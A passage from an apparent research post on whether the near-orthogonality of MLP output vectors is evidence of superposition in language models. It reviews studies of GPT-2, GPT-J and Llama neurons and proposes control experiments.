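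None of these explanations requires more features than dimensions, and all are compatible with nearly orthogonal output vectors. They could also be true alongside superposition, which probably still accounts for part of the polysemanticity in language models.

### What speaks for the argument

The best defence of the argument is that training could have destroyed near-orthogonality but did not. *Representational Capacity* found that some trained models lack nearly orthogonal token embeddings, even though embeddings, like MLP output vectors, start out random. In the models that Hu and colleagues studied, training also raised the overlaps in some attention matrices much more than the overlaps between MLP output vectors.

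Large shared components in a model's output vectors would make it harder to keep many features apart. That near-orthogonality survives is therefore slight evidence for superposition. The strength of this evidence depends on how often near-orthogonality also survives in models that don't need to keep many features apart.

Later layers also seem to use the directions that neurons write. This would support the third premise, because a direction that later neurons read separately is much more plausible as a feature than one that only exists in the weights.

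### Do later layers read the output vectors?

*GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* looked for such connections in the weights of the smallest GPT-2. For each neuron, the researchers tried to rebuild its input weight vector as a plain sum of vectors that the neuron might need to detect. The candidates were token embeddings, output vectors from the MLP layers and the corresponding vectors from the attention layers. Starting with the candidates most similar to the input weight vector, the researchers added each one that brought the sum closer to it.

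In the first MLP layer, more than 80% of neurons had a cosine of at least 0.5 with a sum of token embeddings and vectors from the attention heads. Most neurons in the first and last layers had a cosine of at least 0.3, as did 30% to 50% of neurons in the middle layers. Most of the sums contained up to 40 vectors.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because a search through many candidates finds good matches by chance. Suppose the target is a random vector in 768 dimensions and there are 50,000 random candidates, about as many as GPT-2 has tokens. Adding up the candidates closest to the target gives these results:

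| Candidates in the sum | Expected cosine with the target |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.62 |

A single candidate rarely has a cosine above 0.15 with the target, but when candidates are summed, their small components along the target add up while their other components mostly cancel. A cosine of 0.5 between the target and a sum of 40 vectors is therefore not enough to show a connection.

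This baseline is rough, since the actual search had stricter rules, including a limited list of candidate neurons for each token. Those rules must have made chance matches harder to find, because many neurons in the middle layers didn't even reach 0.3. A proper comparison would run the same search on random input weight vectors.

The words in the sums are better evidence than the cosines. One neuron in the first layer matched a sum of first names, including "Chris", "Kevin" and "Jeff", with a cosine of 0.69. A cosine that high could occur by chance, but it is very unlikely that so many names would appear together by chance.

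In the strongest match, the input weights of neuron 2,537 in layer 1 had a cosine of 0.91 with a combination of just two output vectors, those of neurons 2,977 and 1,993 in layer 0, both with a negative sign. Two random candidates would reach about 0.21, and no plausible amount of searching would raise that to 0.91. The neuron in layer 1 almost certainly responds to the two earlier neurons being inactive.

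The researchers also tested a connection by changing the model's activations. Neuron 1,321 in layer 7 seems to detect words often followed by "to", such as "bring" and "relating". When they set its output to zero, the score for "to" fell after "In relation" but not after "I was listening". This shows that the neuron has a specific effect, at least on these two prompts.

Both results are evidence that some output vectors work as separate signals. Superposition in this model requires more than 768 such signals, and neither result shows that there are that many. A model could have a few hundred clear connections of this kind without using superposition.

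### Neurons that write what they read

Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, found that in most layers of GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J, neurons' output vectors were most similar to input weight vectors in the same layer. Kearney had expected them to match the input weights of the next few layers best, as they should if neurons mainly communicated with later layers.

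This similarity can't come from communication, because the neurons in an MLP layer all read the residual stream before any of them writes to it. Many neurons write along the direction they read, or in the opposite direction. Kearney called these preserve and erase neurons, and removed a few from layer 1 of GPT-2 Medium to test them. Removing an erase neuron greatly raised the correlation between the layer's input and output along that neuron's direction, while removing a preserve neuron eliminated the correlation or made it negative.

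Kearney suggests that preserve neurons protect a feature from interference from overlapping features. If so, they would be fairly direct evidence of superposition, since perpendicular features wouldn't interfere with each other. But a model might also strengthen a signal because its confidence in that signal has increased, and the removal tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

Gerstner and Schütze studied the same relationship in 12 newer models with gated layers, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models. In every model, the typical cosine between a neuron's linear input vector and its output vector was positive in the early and middle layers and negative near the end. This suggests that earlier layers tend to add to what they detect and the last layers tend to reduce it.

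In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons had an absolute cosine above 0.5 between their output vector and one of their two input vectors. In layers 7 to 11, the share was as high as half. At this model's width of 3,072, cosines between random vectors have a standard deviation of 0.018, so a cosine of 0.5 is far beyond chance. The output vectors are therefore not random relative to their neurons' input vectors, even though they can look random when compared only with one another.

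This also affects how many features the output vectors could represent. A neuron that strengthens or weakens an existing direction doesn't add a new feature to the residual stream. But if a vector has a cosine of 0.5 with another, its component perpendicular to that other vector is 87% of its length, so these neurons may also add related information. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron that detects "Ireland" and writes "Dublin". A count of features should therefore neither exclude all such neurons nor treat each one as a separate feature.

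### Tests that could tell the difference

A useful test has to give different results for models with and without superposition. The most direct way to find one is to train models on artificial data with a known number of features, using fewer features than dimensions for some models and many more for others. If the two groups' output vectors had similar cosines, near-orthogonality would not be evidence for or against superposition. If the cosines differed, the size of the difference would show what to look for in language models.

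For existing models, each measurement needs closely matched controls. An equal number of random vectors of the same width shows what the space alone would produce, and the dispute over concepts shows why the controls should also go through every later step of the analysis. Researchers could also randomly reassign a layer's output vectors to its neurons. The cosines between the vectors would stay the same, but the model would probably stop working. Any measure that doesn't change under this shuffle, including the mean absolute cosine, doesn't capture the connection between what a neuron detects and what it writes.

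Weighting the overlaps by joint activation would bring that connection in. For each pair of neurons in a layer, researchers could average the size of aᵢaⱼ, the product of the two activations, over many tokens. They could then use these averages as weights:

weighted overlap = Σ E|aᵢaⱼ| |cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)| / Σ E|aᵢaⱼ|

Both sums run over all pairs of different neurons, and E is the average over tokens. Suppose only two pairs in a layer are ever active together, always with the same strength. One pair has a cosine of 0.30 and is active together on one token in 10,000, and the other has a cosine of 0.03 and is active together on one token in ten. The plain average of the two cosines is 0.165, but the weighted overlap is 0.030 because the pair with the larger cosine is so rarely active together.

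The shuffled layer is the baseline for this measure. If training arranged the vectors to limit interference, the real value should be lower than the shuffled one. If neurons that are active together write related information, as the work on semantic structure suggests, it should be higher. If training left the angles to chance, the two should be about equal. The first two effects could both occur in one layer and cancel out, so it would help to analyse related and unrelated pairs separately.

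To test whether the model uses the directions, researchers could remove one neuron's contribution at a time and check whether this changes only the later neurons and predictions that depend on it. This would repeat the experiment with "to" for thousands of neurons and many texts. As a control, they could remove a random direction of the same strength. Finding more than d directions with specific effects of their own would be much stronger evidence of superposition than any set of angles.

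A related experiment could test whether later layers filter out interference. Researchers would add a neuron's output vector to the residual stream in increasing amounts, on texts where that neuron is normally inactive. If the model uses thresholds to keep overlapping features apart, amounts typical of interference should have little effect, while amounts typical of a real signal should have a large one. An effect that grew in proportion to the amount added would suggest that the model does not filter out interference in this way.
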